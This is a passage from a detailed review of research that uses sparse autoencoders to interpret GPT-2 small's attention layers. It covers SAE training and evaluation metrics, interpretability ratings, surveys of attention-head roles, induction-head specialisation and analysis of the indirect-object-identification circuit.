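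Resampling is also slow. According to Bloom, the loss has to settle after each round before the next round can start or training can stop. His SAEs with about 50,000 features had taken around 20 hours to train on a billion tokens, with three rounds of resampling. Without resampling, he trained SAEs with 25,000 features on 300 million tokens in three hours.

Bloom first credited much of this to ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead features toward the part of the activation the SAE is missing. After publication, someone pointed out an error in the implementation of that term. Bloom then ran further tests and concluded that some of the drop in dead features had come from using a smaller dictionary.

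### Results for the twelve layers

The February report and the June paper give the same L0 and loss recovered for every layer. The dead-feature figures below are from the February report. The interpretability figures are from the June paper, for which the team rated new samples.

| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Dead features | Live features judged interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
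| 0 | 3 | 99% | 13% | 97% | 82.2–99.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 49% | 87% | 69.3–96.2% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 20% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 8% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 5% | 97% | 82.8–99.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 40% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 28% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 58% | 70% | 50.6–85.3% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 37% | 60% | 40.6–77.3% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 48% | 77% | 57.7–90.1% |
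| 10 | 16 | 85% | 41% | 80% | 61.4–92.3% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 84% | 63% | 43.9–80.1% |

Kissane and colleagues say that their SAEs often have fewer than 20 active features and often recover more than 80% of the loss, and that often more than 80% of the live features are interpretable. The first two claims are fair for GPT-2 small, where eight of the twelve layers have an L0 below 20 and ten recover more than 80% of the loss. The third is generous, since only layers 0, 1, 2 and 4 exceed 80% interpretable, and layers 5 and 10 are at exactly 80%. The wording dates from February, when seven layers were rated above 80%.

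The layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss with about three active features per token, and the raters could interpret nearly every feature they looked at. This is probably because the first attention layer receives only token and position embeddings, so its SAE has less to represent. The layer 8 SAE is the weakest on both measures, with 76% of the loss recovered and 60% of live features interpretable.

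The dead-feature column varies most, from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in layer 11, where about 3,900 of 24,576 features were live. Layer 7 had twice the width of layer 4 but fewer live features, about 20,600 compared with 23,300, because 58% of its 49,152 features were dead. Resampling had clearly not solved the problem, and researchers studied the causes of dead features more closely in 2025 and 2026.

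Dead features don't harm the reconstruction. The 3,900 live features in layer 11 recovered 89% of the loss with eight active at a time. These figures could mean that the last attention layer does fewer distinct things than the others, or that training missed many rare features that matter little for the average loss.

The method does not seem to work much worse on attention than on MLPs. A reader of the February report asked about the MLPs of GPT-2 small, where he was recovering only about 40%. A reply on the team's behalf said that they had found slightly worse results for MLPs than for attention, but nothing as low as 40%. The remark was informal and gave no figures, but the team would probably have noticed if MLPs had been much easier.

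The results made them optimistic about larger models, since they had needed so little new tuning. That optimism seems justified for reconstruction but less so for the dictionaries themselves, because nearly the same recipe wasted a twentieth of the features in one layer and most of them in another.

### How the raters judged features

For each layer, two of the June paper's authors together inspected 30 randomly chosen live features, using the same fairly strict standard as for GELU-2L. (The interval for layer 0 fits 28 of 29 features slightly better than 29 of 30.) They used a dashboard for each feature that showed the feature's 20 strongest examples and marked the source tokens with the largest direct feature attribution in each. The dashboard also showed each head's share of the decoder weights and estimated which tokens' logits the feature raises or lowers.

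The estimate is a matrix product. Multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ by W_O gives its contribution to the residual stream, and multiplying that by the unembedding matrix W_U gives an approximate change in every token's logit:

logit effect ≈ W_U W_O dᵢ

The estimate ignores whatever later layers do with the feature, so it should be most reliable in layer 11 and least in layer 0.

A feature on Neuronpedia from the layer 2 SAE illustrates how much judgement this takes. It is active on about one token in 4,800. Head 2.9 accounts for 26% of its decoder weights, the largest share of any head. The tokens whose logits it raises most include "angular", "RGB", "centrif" and "Flow". The site's description, written by the language model GPT-4o mini, is "concepts related to scale and magnitude in various contexts". Raters might disagree about whether to accept that, depending on how strict they are.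 The two authors rated features together, so there are no separate scores to show how often they would have disagreed. They expected that they had wrongly accepted some features and had missed patterns in others that were too abstract to spot on a dashboard.

The February ratings came from a weaker sample than the June ratings, which covered 30 live features per layer. In February, the team looked at the first 30 features in each layer and set aside the dead ones. If dead features were as common among those 30 as in the whole layer, only about five were left to rate in layer 11. The June figures are lower than February's in six layers and higher in three, and the largest change is in layer 9, from 85% to 77%.

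Thirty features is a small sample, so Kissane and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method to find the range of true percentages that fit it reasonably well. In layer 8 they judged 18 of 30 features interpretable, or 60%, and the interval runs from 40.6% to 77.3%. If the true share were 40.6%, a sample of 30 would contain 18 or more interpretable features only 2.5% of the time, and 18 or fewer would be equally rare if the true share were 77.3%.

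Many of the differences in the table are therefore too small to be meaningful. Layers 8 and 11 differ by one feature out of 30, which is not a good reason to call layer 8 less interpretable. The same is true of the layers at 77% and those at 80%. Even the difference between 60% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

Layers 8 and 11 seem worse than layers 0, 2 and 4, since their intervals don't overlap with those of the earlier layers. The difference between layer 1 (87%) and layer 8 is doubtful. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04, but twelve layers make 66 pairs, and a few of those might well differ this much by chance.

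Across the pooled samples, raters accepted about 89% of the features in the first six layers and about 71% in the last six. With some 180 features in each group, this gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. The later features may be less coherent, or they may be coherent in more abstract ways that raters find harder to recognise. The intervals can't be used to tell which, because they account only for sampling error and not for mistakes by the raters.

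The percentages also exclude dead features. When these are counted, about 92% of all layer 4 features are both live and interpretable, compared with about 10% in layer 11. Dead features can be ignored when explaining the model's activity on a given text, but they matter when choosing how wide to make the next SAE.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

For a given layer, raising the L1 coefficient lowers L0 and makes the reconstruction worse. Training several SAEs with different coefficients therefore gives a curve of loss recovered against L0. A better training method or a wider dictionary can shift this curve, so that the SAE recovers more of the loss with the same number of active features. Researchers call the best attainable curve the Pareto frontier.

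Kissane and colleagues write that, with limited compute, their SAEs are probably far from the best possible trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered. They had aimed for an L0 of about 20 and about 80% of the loss recovered, close to what Bricken and colleagues had reported for their MLP. The table gives only one point per layer, so we can't tell from it how far each SAE is from the best trade-off. Layers 1, 5 and 8 all have an L0 of 20 and recover 78%, 85% and 76% of the loss. The lower figures for layers 1 and 8 could mean that those layers are harder to decompose. They could equally mean that their SAEs trained less well, and the layer 5 SAE also had twice as many features.

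Since the team chose the penalty for each layer with a target in mind, the similar L0 values in the table are partly their own doing, and poor evidence that most layers use 15 to 21 features per token. Bloom kept the penalty fixed across his residual-stream SAEs, and their L0 went from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. Even this growth is partly an artefact, as Georg Lange pointed out to him. Suppose every activation vector doubles in length. The squared error then grows fourfold and the L1 penalty only twofold:

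4 × error + 2λ × penalty = 4 × (error + (λ/2) × penalty)

The same coefficient now exerts half as much pressure toward sparsity. Residual-stream activations have larger norms in later layers, so a fixed coefficient leaves more features active there.

Nobody knew what L0 to aim for. Kissane and colleagues thought that a residual stream might well need more active features than an attention layer, and that a larger model might need more than a small one. Their only SAE from a larger model, Gemma-2B, has an L0 of 90. Bloom came to accept much higher values than he had once considered ideal, because the features still seemed interpretable in spot checks.

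L0 is also only an average. It is 20 whether 20 features fire on every token or 20,000 features each fire on one token in a thousand, and researchers hope for the second case. Bloom warns about features that fire on more than one token in a hundred, or even one in ten. These generally make no sense to a human reader but improve the reconstruction immensely, and they made the statistics from some of his earlier training runs deceptively good. He therefore recommends plotting how often each feature fires as well as computing the average.

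The raters could also miss such dense features, because a random sample of 30 out of 20,000 will almost certainly not include any of a handful, even though these may account for much of the activity on every token. The 80% figure counts each live feature in the dictionary once, so the interpretable share of what is active on a typical token could be higher or lower.

Researchers at Anthropic gave a similar warning in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research journal. They wrote that an SAE's training loss is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are, and that the connection may not hold at larger scale.

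### Why loss recovered misleads

Loss recovered is measured against the increase in loss from setting an activation to zero, which depends heavily on where the activation is in the model. Zeroing one attention layer's output leaves the other eleven attention layers, all the MLPs and the rest of the residual stream in place. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that layer, and the predictions may become about as bad as guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

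The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Invented example | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an attention layer | 3.30 | 3.33 | 3.45 | 80% |
| SAE on the residual stream | 3.30 | 3.60 | 10.80 | 96% |

The residual-stream SAE has the better percentage, but it adds 0.30 to the model's loss, compared with 0.03 for the other SAE.

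In Bloom's tests, GPT-2 small had a loss of about 3.3 on its own and between 3.32 and 3.57 with one of his SAEs in place, depending on the layer. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 10.8, even the worst of these SAEs recovers about 96% of the increase. The SAEs for the attention layers mostly recover between 76% and 90%, but this does not mean that Bloom's reconstruct better.

Kissane and colleagues recommend also recording the raw losses, but their table has only percentages. Raw losses can mislead in the opposite direction. In the invented example, an attention SAE that outputs only zeros adds just 0.15 to the loss, half as much as the residual-stream SAE, because the model performs fairly well without that one layer. Readers need both the raw loss, which shows how much damage the SAE does, and the percentage, which shows how much of the layer's contribution it preserves.

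Some researchers also think zero is the wrong baseline even within a single layer. Later layers never received all zeros from an attention layer during training, so the model may do badly partly because the input is unusual. Kissane and colleagues mention two alternatives that may be more principled. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many texts, which removes only the information specific to the current text. Resample ablation inserts the activation from another, randomly chosen text, which gives later layers realistic values with the wrong information.

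Suppose that in the invented attention layer, mean ablation raises the loss from 3.30 to 3.40, resample ablation raises it to 3.42, and the loss with the SAE is still 3.33. The same SAE then scores 80% against zero ablation, 75% against resample ablation and 70% against mean ablation.

The choice of baseline matters because an SAE outputs its decoder bias b_d when no feature is active, and Bloom noticed that in some of his SAEs this bias ended up close to a typical activation vector. In the example, an SAE whose bias equals the mean activation and whose features never fire would give a loss of 3.40. It would recover a third of the loss relative to zero ablation, with an L0 of zero and no information about the text. Relative to mean ablation, it would correctly score 0%. Part of each percentage in the twelve-layer table may come from such a constant. The team kept the zero baseline to make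 its results easier to compare with those of Bricken and colleagues.

Another objection is that the loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.1. If inserting the SAE swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", the loss on this token stays the same, although the prediction has changed. KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions, is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.42 here.

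In the discussion of *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), one commenter argued that KL divergence is the better measure because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities. Another doubted that SAEs should be so faithful, since some differences between the distributions may be random noise that needs no explanation. If the purpose is to reverse-engineer the model, the first commenter has the stronger case, because a researcher can hardly know in advance which differences are noise.

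Every version of the score is also an average over ordinary text, so a good score can hide failures on particular kinds of input. The team trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024, so the SAEs may do worse on long documents. Some late-layer SAEs with respectable percentages in the table later proved unreliable on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

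## February to June 2024: feature families and attention heads

Most live features in GPT-2 small follow a recognisable pattern, and the team next sorted them into families of features with similar triggers, sources and effects. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes eight families, three already seen in GELU-2L and five new. In March 2024 the team used the features to work out what each of the model's 144 attention heads does.

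### Families shared with the two-layer model

The team found many induction features in the middle and late layers. One in layer 5 predicts a hyphen. It fires on a token that came just before a hyphen earlier in the text, and it raises the hyphen logit. Direct feature attribution (DFA) traces its activation to the earlier hyphen, and its decoder weights point mainly to head 5.5, a known induction head.

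They also repeated their automatic search for such features in layer 6, which has a single induction head, 6.9. Candidates needed at least 50% weight-based attribution to that head, down from 60% in the earlier search. Of 158 candidates, 117 (74%) passed the behavioural test from the two-layer model, close to the 77% in GELU-2L. No features passed in a control sample with less than 20% attribution to head 6.9. Decoder weights therefore seem to predict induction behaviour about as well in GPT-2 small as in the smaller model.

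The 117 features make up about 0.7% of layer 6's live features, compared with 3.6% in GELU-2L. GPT-2 small has induction heads in at least three layers and the search covered one of them, so the lower share doesn't mean that the model relies less on induction.

Both context families also reappeared. Several features of head 6.7 fire in short passages about payment, vegetation, recruiting or death, and a feature in layer 0 fires in text about cars. The features most closely tied to head 5.10 raise the logits of words that suit the current context, much as the pets feature did in GELU-2L. The evidence is weaker here because the team relied on dashboards and did not repeat the detailed tests they had run on the "Which" and pets features.

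### Five new families

The team never came across the other five families in GELU-2L, although they had not checked all of its features.

| Family | Fires when | Source token according to DFA | Effect on the output | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | The current token occurred earlier | Its earlier occurrence | None reported | 3.0 |
| Successor | A sequence of numbers, dates or letters is under way | The previous item | Raises the next item | 9.1 |
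| Name mover | A name from the text may come next | Earlier occurrences of the name | Strongly raises the name | 9.9 and 9.6 |
| Suppression | A certain token occurred earlier | Its earlier occurrences | Strongly lowers that token | 10.7 |
| N-gram | The text reads "two and a", or the same with another number | None reported | Raises "half" | None reported |

Duplicate token features are easy to confuse with induction features because both fire on a repeated token, but DFA distinguishes them by the earlier token each one draws on. If the text runs "A B … A", an induction feature at the second A draws on B, while a duplicate token feature draws on the first A. The duplicate token features are in layer 3, so they may matter mainly as input to later heads rather than by directly raising any particular token's logit.

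The team's most fully illustrated successor feature is in layer 9. It draws on an earlier "16" and raises the logit of "17". Its strongest examples include numbered lists and footnotes, where 17 does come next, but also a news report about suspects "aged 16 to 43" and a pair of concert dates, 16 and 19 September. The feature seems to fire when another number is due after an earlier 16, and it raises the logit of 17 whether or not the numbers are consecutive.

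A typical name mover feature, also in layer 9, predicts "James". The team found relatively many name mover features among the first 30 features they inspected and suggested that these might explain a surprisingly large part of what the late attention layers do. That is a guess from a small sample, and a feature for one name may fire rarely.

Suppression features have the opposite effect. One in layer 10 responds to an earlier "paper" and makes the model less likely to predict "paper" again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already described this mechanism in head 10.7, which lowers a token's logit if earlier layers predict that token and it appears earlier in the text. This corrects a tendency to copy too readily and makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall. On some narrow tasks the right answer is a copy, so earlier studies of those tasks had found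 "negative heads" that systematically favoured the wrong answer.

The "and a half" feature was the only one of the five with no known counterpart among attention heads. It surprised the team because predicting "half" seems to require a logical AND of two conditions, that the latest words are "and a" and that a number comes before them. They would have expected an MLP to compute this, but attention could also do it if a head's attention score were high only when the query encodes "the latest words are 'and a'" and the key encodes "this token is a number". The team did not test whether GPT-2 small does it this way.

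### Agreement with earlier work

The decoder weights link the other four behaviours to the same heads that earlier researchers had identified without SAEs. The team took this agreement as a sign that their method was working.

The argument has some force because SAE training uses no information about what any head does. Each layer has 12 heads, so attributions unrelated to the heads' real roles would match the known head about one time in twelve. The actual attributions matched the known head for duplicate tokens, succession and suppression, and the known pair for name movers. However, this is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because the team chose which features to present. Their dashboards also showed each head's share of the decoder weights, so the team was more likely to notice features that matched a well-known head.

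The team also think their report probably overrepresents the feature families they already expected, because those were easier to notice. They knew what to look for, since Conmy had co-written the earlier papers on successor heads, name movers and copy suppression, and Kissane had compiled a wiki of known attention heads in 2023.

Agreement with earlier work is therefore decent evidence that these particular attributions are right, but it doesn't show what share of a layer's features belongs to known families, or how well the method works on behaviour nobody has studied, where it would be most useful. The "and a half" feature is the only example of such behaviour, and there was no earlier result to check it against.

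### Ten features for each of 144 heads

Krzyzanowski inspected all the heads and published the results in March in *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024). For each head, he ranked the layer's features by the head's share of their decoder weights, then read the dashboards of the top ten and looked for a common theme. Head 7.9 had a 49% share of its top feature's weights, compared with the roughly 8% it would have if the weights were spread evenly over the 12 heads.

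Ranking features by DFA would have taken more computation than the ranking the team used. The two rankings roughly agreed in spot checks, with exceptions such as head 8.5, and the team recommended the DFA ranking to anyone repeating the survey.

The features became more abstract from the early layers to about layer 9, and then less so.

- In layers 0 to 3, most features concern single tokens, pairs of tokens, particular verbs or fragments of names. The top six features of head 0.1 are all variants of "of".
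- From layer 4 onward, more features concern grammatical structure or meaning. Eight of the ten features for head 7.9 involve reasons and justification, in phrases such as "just because" and "for which". Head 8.5 handles compound constructions such as "either A or B".
- Layer 9 has some of the most complex features. Those of head 9.0 concern matters such as what is happening to time, where someone should focus, and things people do with their eyes.
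- Layer 10 still has some complex groups, including a head for counterfactuals and tense. Layer 11 consists mostly of grammatical adjustments and the completion of common word pairs, although one of its heads tracks context over long distances.

Simple features appear throughout the model, so the trend describes only what is distinctive about each layer. "Abstract" is also one annotator's impression, not a rating on a defined scale. The return to syntax in layer 11 is plausible because that layer is close to the final choice of a token, but it may also result partly from that layer's SAE, in which most features were dead.

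Krzyzanowski went through the heads from layer 0 upward and counted 39 whose features formed a surprising group he had not seen in an earlier head. One was head 8.1, whose ten features all copy prepositions. For each feature, the head attends to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raises the logit of the same word.

The survey was also a better test of agreement with earlier work than the feature families had been, because Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads others had studied. The post by robertzk lists nine matches:

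- induction heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10
- head 4.11, which attends to the previous token
- duplicate token head 3.0
- successor head 9.1
- copy suppression head 10.7

The pattern was very clear in some heads. All ten features of head 6.9 were induction features, and eight of the ten for head 3.0 were duplicate token features.

The survey also missed some known roles. For some heads that take part in indirect object identification, none of the top ten features reflected that role. The team suggest that the task may not be those heads' main function, which is plausible, since head 10.7 also looked quite different on narrow tasks than on ordinary text. If so, the survey may show what a head does most distinctively but miss the role that made researchers notice it.

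### How many heads have more than one role?

A head with only one role is monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic. Krzyzanowski judged 14 of the 144 heads (9.7%) plausibly monosemantic because all ten of their features seemed related. Another 8 would have qualified except for one or two features, and 4 were plausibly bisemantic, with features in exactly two groups. He classed the remaining 81.9% as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues summarise this as at least 90% of heads having multiple roles, which counts every head except the first 14. Counting the 8 near-monosemantic heads as monosemantic too lowers the figure to 85%.

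They describe the result as a lower bound. One clearly unrelated feature in the top ten is enough to show that a head has more than one role, but ten related features are only weak evidence that it has just one. If a fifth of a head's features served a second role, ten features drawn at random would all miss it 11% of the time, and if only a tenth did, 35% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the actual ten were not drawn at random. The ranking favours features that one head produces almost alone, so the top ten could miss a role that the head shares with other heads, however much the model depends on it.

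Showing that an attention head has a single role requires a different kind of evidence. *Copy Suppression* examined head 10.7 across the whole training distribution and explained 76.9% of its impact with one mechanism. Even this result shows only that the head has one main role.

The evidence for multiple roles isn't conclusive either, though uninterpretable features can't explain most of it. Raters could interpret about 80% of live features in GPT-2 small, and a feature that annotators can't interpret can't be counted as related to the head's other nine. If each of a head's ten features had an independent 80% chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable in only 11% of heads, even if every head had a single role. That is close to the survey's 9.7%. But at the same rate, about 68% of single-role heads would have at least eight interpretable features and would therefore pass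 if up to two exceptions were allowed, whereas only 15% of the surveyed heads did.

Deciding which features count as related is harder. Head 8.1 has features for different prepositions, and the annotator grouped them as one role. Head 5.10 has ten features for different contexts, some unrelated in topic, and he classed it as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues say one could just as plausibly call it a general "context" head with one role.

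SAEs make this judgement harder because they split induction into many features. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also split succession this way. The annotator has to group the related features by eye.

Luger and colleagues also describe a head that could easily be mistaken for polysemantic. The head is in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, and earlier work had linked it to answering multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers, with different features involved in each case. In every case, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Its key matrix mapped features for different kinds of relevant content close together, even though they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one role, but they examined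 only a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

An annotator working from ten dashboards could well have counted several roles for that head, so the survey's count is a lower bound only if the annotator's groups match the distinctions the model uses. Most heads in GPT-2 small probably have several roles, since so few came close to passing, but the 90% figure depends heavily on how broadly one describes a role.

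### Testing head 10.2 without SAEs

The team checked one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using SAEs. Its top features suggested two unrelated tasks. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" makes another 8 likely after "Image 5/". The other is completing web addresses, such as the string of letters and digits that follows "pic.twitter.com/".

They made a synthetic dataset for each job, ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, and measured the average change in loss. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both datasets.

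This is good evidence that head 10.2 contributes to both tasks. The comparison with other heads shows that removing just any head from layer 10 would not do the same damage. But removing head 10.2 might still be unusually disruptive on all text, perhaps because later layers depend on some constant part of its output. A third task on which the head made little difference would have ruled this out. The team also looked for examples of other heads' supposed roles in ordinary web text, with messier results. Their descriptions of these roles were often too broad, such as "succession" for a head that handled only integers.

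Luger and colleagues found a clearer case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of the model's heads helps track the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to a previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the head on a broad range of text and found that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers expect to find more heads like it.

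Even there, a plausible label proved slightly wrong. The head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. This limit was not apparent from the individual examples. Labels based on ten dashboards per head presumably contain many errors of this size.

A head can also have several roles without the interference that superposition causes. An MLP neuron writes to only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head in GPT-2 small has a z vector with 64 entries, so it can write the results of unrelated tasks in different directions. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, although they did not determine whether their own example involved superposition.

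### Why layer 5 has two induction heads

Language models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing, and researchers had long wondered why. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two, 5.1 and 5.5. Their top features suggested that they differ in how much of the earlier text has to match the current text.

Suppose a text contains "the old mill" and later repeats "the old". A head doing short-prefix induction attends to "mill" because the single token "old" matches. A head doing long-prefix induction does so only if the longer prefix "the old" matches. A longer match is usually better evidence that the text is repeating itself, since many different words can follow "old".

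The difference was visible in two features that both predict a hyphen. The strongest examples for the feature tied to head 5.1 all had at least two matching tokens before the hyphen, and the very strongest had four, while almost all of those for the feature tied to head 5.5 had only one. Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea in four ways without using SAEs.

1. They generated repeated sequences of random tokens with matching prefixes of different lengths. For each head, they measured the induction score, the average attention to the token that should come next by induction. Head 5.1 rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5 was already at about 0.7 with one.

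2. They measured how much each head directly raised the logit of the correct next token. The contribution of head 5.1 rose sharply with longer prefixes, while that of head 5.5 stayed roughly constant.

3. They took a random sample of ordinary text and kept the places where a head gave at least moderate attention to some token other than the start-of-text marker. Head 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction there, and head 5.5 mostly short-prefix induction.

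4. They found real examples of long-prefix induction and replaced one token with a random one, so that only a single token still matched. In the example above, this would turn the second "the old" into something like "seven old". The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5 still had an average score of 0.43.

The fourth test is the most convincing because it changes the length of the match in otherwise natural text. On random sequences, head 5.1 still attends somewhat to the right token after a single match, so the specialisation is not absolute. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the two heads are not simply duplicates.

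The researchers used the SAEs to suggest what to test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found long-prefix induction in 2023, without SAEs, in a two-layer attention-only model, although Kissane and Krzyzanowski did not know this when they began. Both induction heads in that model did it, whereas in GPT-2 small one head specializes in long-prefix induction and the other in standard induction. The team also saw signs of both types of head in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model.

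The finding explains only the two heads in layer 5. The survey also listed 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 as induction heads, though it described 7.2 as non-standard. The team did not work out how these three differ from one another or from the layer 5 pair.

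## 2024: tests on a known circuit

The feature families and the survey of heads relied mostly on people reading dashboards. A harder test is whether SAEs find parts that the model actually uses for a behaviour whose mechanism researchers already know. A good case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

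Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 attention heads that perform most of this task. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. The average over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name was more probable than the repeated one in 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because many plausible next words are neither name.

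### The circuit and the gap in it

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit, the set of components that together produce the behaviour, backward from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the activations passed along chosen connections between components with activations from another prompt, which had three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, those connections carried information needed for the task. The circuit they found works in three steps.

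1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and induction heads attend to the token after it. Their outputs mark the name as a repeat and carry information about where it first appeared.

2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and bring this information forward. It changes the queries of the name mover heads.

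3. The name mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" more than to "John", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

The circuit also has backup name mover heads, which take over if the regular ones are removed, and negative name mover heads, including the copy suppression head 10.7, which lower the correct name's logit.

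The S-inhibition heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a positional signal, which indicates where it first appeared. Kissane and colleagues point out that Wang's team never worked out what the positional signal consists of. It could be the name's absolute position in the text, the distance between the two occurrences, the order of the names, or something else.

### Three features in layer 5

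Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues used their GPT-2 small SAEs to look for the answer in *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024). They focused on layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5.

They replaced the layer's concatenated z with its SAE reconstruction plus the error term, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Setting one feature's activation to zero then removes only that feature. Without the error term, the result would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

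Hundreds of features fired at the second "John" in at least one of 100 prompts. The team ablated them one at a time, and only three of these ablations lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Ablating the error term had little effect by comparison, so the dictionary had captured most of what the task needs from this layer. The team then removed each feature only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read. The same three features stood out, so they seem to act through the route that Wang and colleagues described.

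All three features fire on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". With John as the repeated name, IOI prompts begin either "When John and Mary" or "When Mary and John". Two of the features matter for "John and Mary" prompts and fire on a repeated token that earlier came before "and". The third matters for "Mary and John" prompts and fires on a repeated token that earlier came after "and". The positional signal might therefore be whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

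Through ablation, the team found similar features in two other layers without looking for them. Two features in layer 6 fire on a repeated token that came before "and" earlier in the text. One feature in layer 3 responds to "and" or "or". Its label describes the repeated token as coming before the conjunction, but in the published examples, such as "and Flores" and "or tablet", it comes after.

The three layer 5 features come mainly from head 5.5. Its attention pattern would show only induction on both templates, so a researcher studying whole heads could easily miss the difference. For "John and Mary" prompts the mechanism is easy to guess, because an induction head attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and". In the other template that token is "went", and the team did not explain how the model computes the feature.

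The ablations were essential, because a feature can fire on the right prompts without the model relying on it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that fire more often when GPT-2 small fails at IOI, using one of Bloom's residual-stream SAEs. The strongest was a feature for cryptographic keys. It fired when the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. One might conclude that the feature disrupts the circuit. But removing it left 2 correct answers out of 45 where there had been 3, and a different feature ranked first in four of the five prompt sets they generated. (Their overall failure rate of about 20% doesn't contradict the 99.3% above. They counted every next word other than the correct name as a failure, while Wang and colleagues compared only the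 two names.)

### Checks that need no SAE

The team called their hypothesis bold and tested it without SAEs. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%.

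In one altered prompt, the team replaced every name with a random one, added filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and put more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name. These changes removed the information about which name had repeated, where it was and how far apart the occurrences were, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". In the other altered prompts, the team changed only the word "and".

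| Change to the prompt | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| New names and both kinds of filler, with "and" kept | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 67.8% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 46.9% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43.6% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 34.5% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33.2% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 28.9% |

Replacing the single word "and" reduced the effect far more than three large changes that kept it. This is strong evidence against absolute position and distance as the main signal. It also counts against the idea that the heads simply mark a name as the first or second in the sentence, because replacing "and" with "alongside" keeps the names in the same order. Some replacements make odd sentences, which might affect the model for other reasons, but "with" and "alongside" read naturally and still removed more than half of the effect.

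These numbers don't fully support the team's claim that the side of "and" *solely* determines the signal. Between 29% and 68% of the logit difference remained without "and". Some of that may come from the token signal, since the names stayed the same in those prompts, and the model may treat "plus" much like "and". The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a weaker positional cue that doesn't need a conjunction.

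### A lookup table for head 9.9

To find out how the name mover heads use the signal, the team traced one route in detail, from the layer 5 attention output through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover head 9.9. They examined the pre-softmax attention score from the final "to" to the second name in the sentence.

Leaving out LayerNorm, the contribution of this route to the score is a product:

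score = x_attn W_OV W_QK x_residᵀ

Here x_attn is the layer 5 attention output and x_resid is the residual stream at the second name. W_OV combines the value and output matrices of head 8.6, and W_QK combines the query and key matrices of head 9.9. The team split x_attn into features with their own SAE and x_resid with one of Bloom's. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ Mᵢⱼ + terms containing a bias or an error

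Here fᵢ is the activation of attention feature i, and gⱼ is the activation of residual-stream feature j. Mᵢⱼ depends only on the model's weights and the two features' directions, so M is a lookup table for how strongly attention feature i makes the head attend to residual-stream feature j. For example, if fᵢ = 2, gⱼ = 3 and Mᵢⱼ = −0.1, the pair lowers the score by 0.6.

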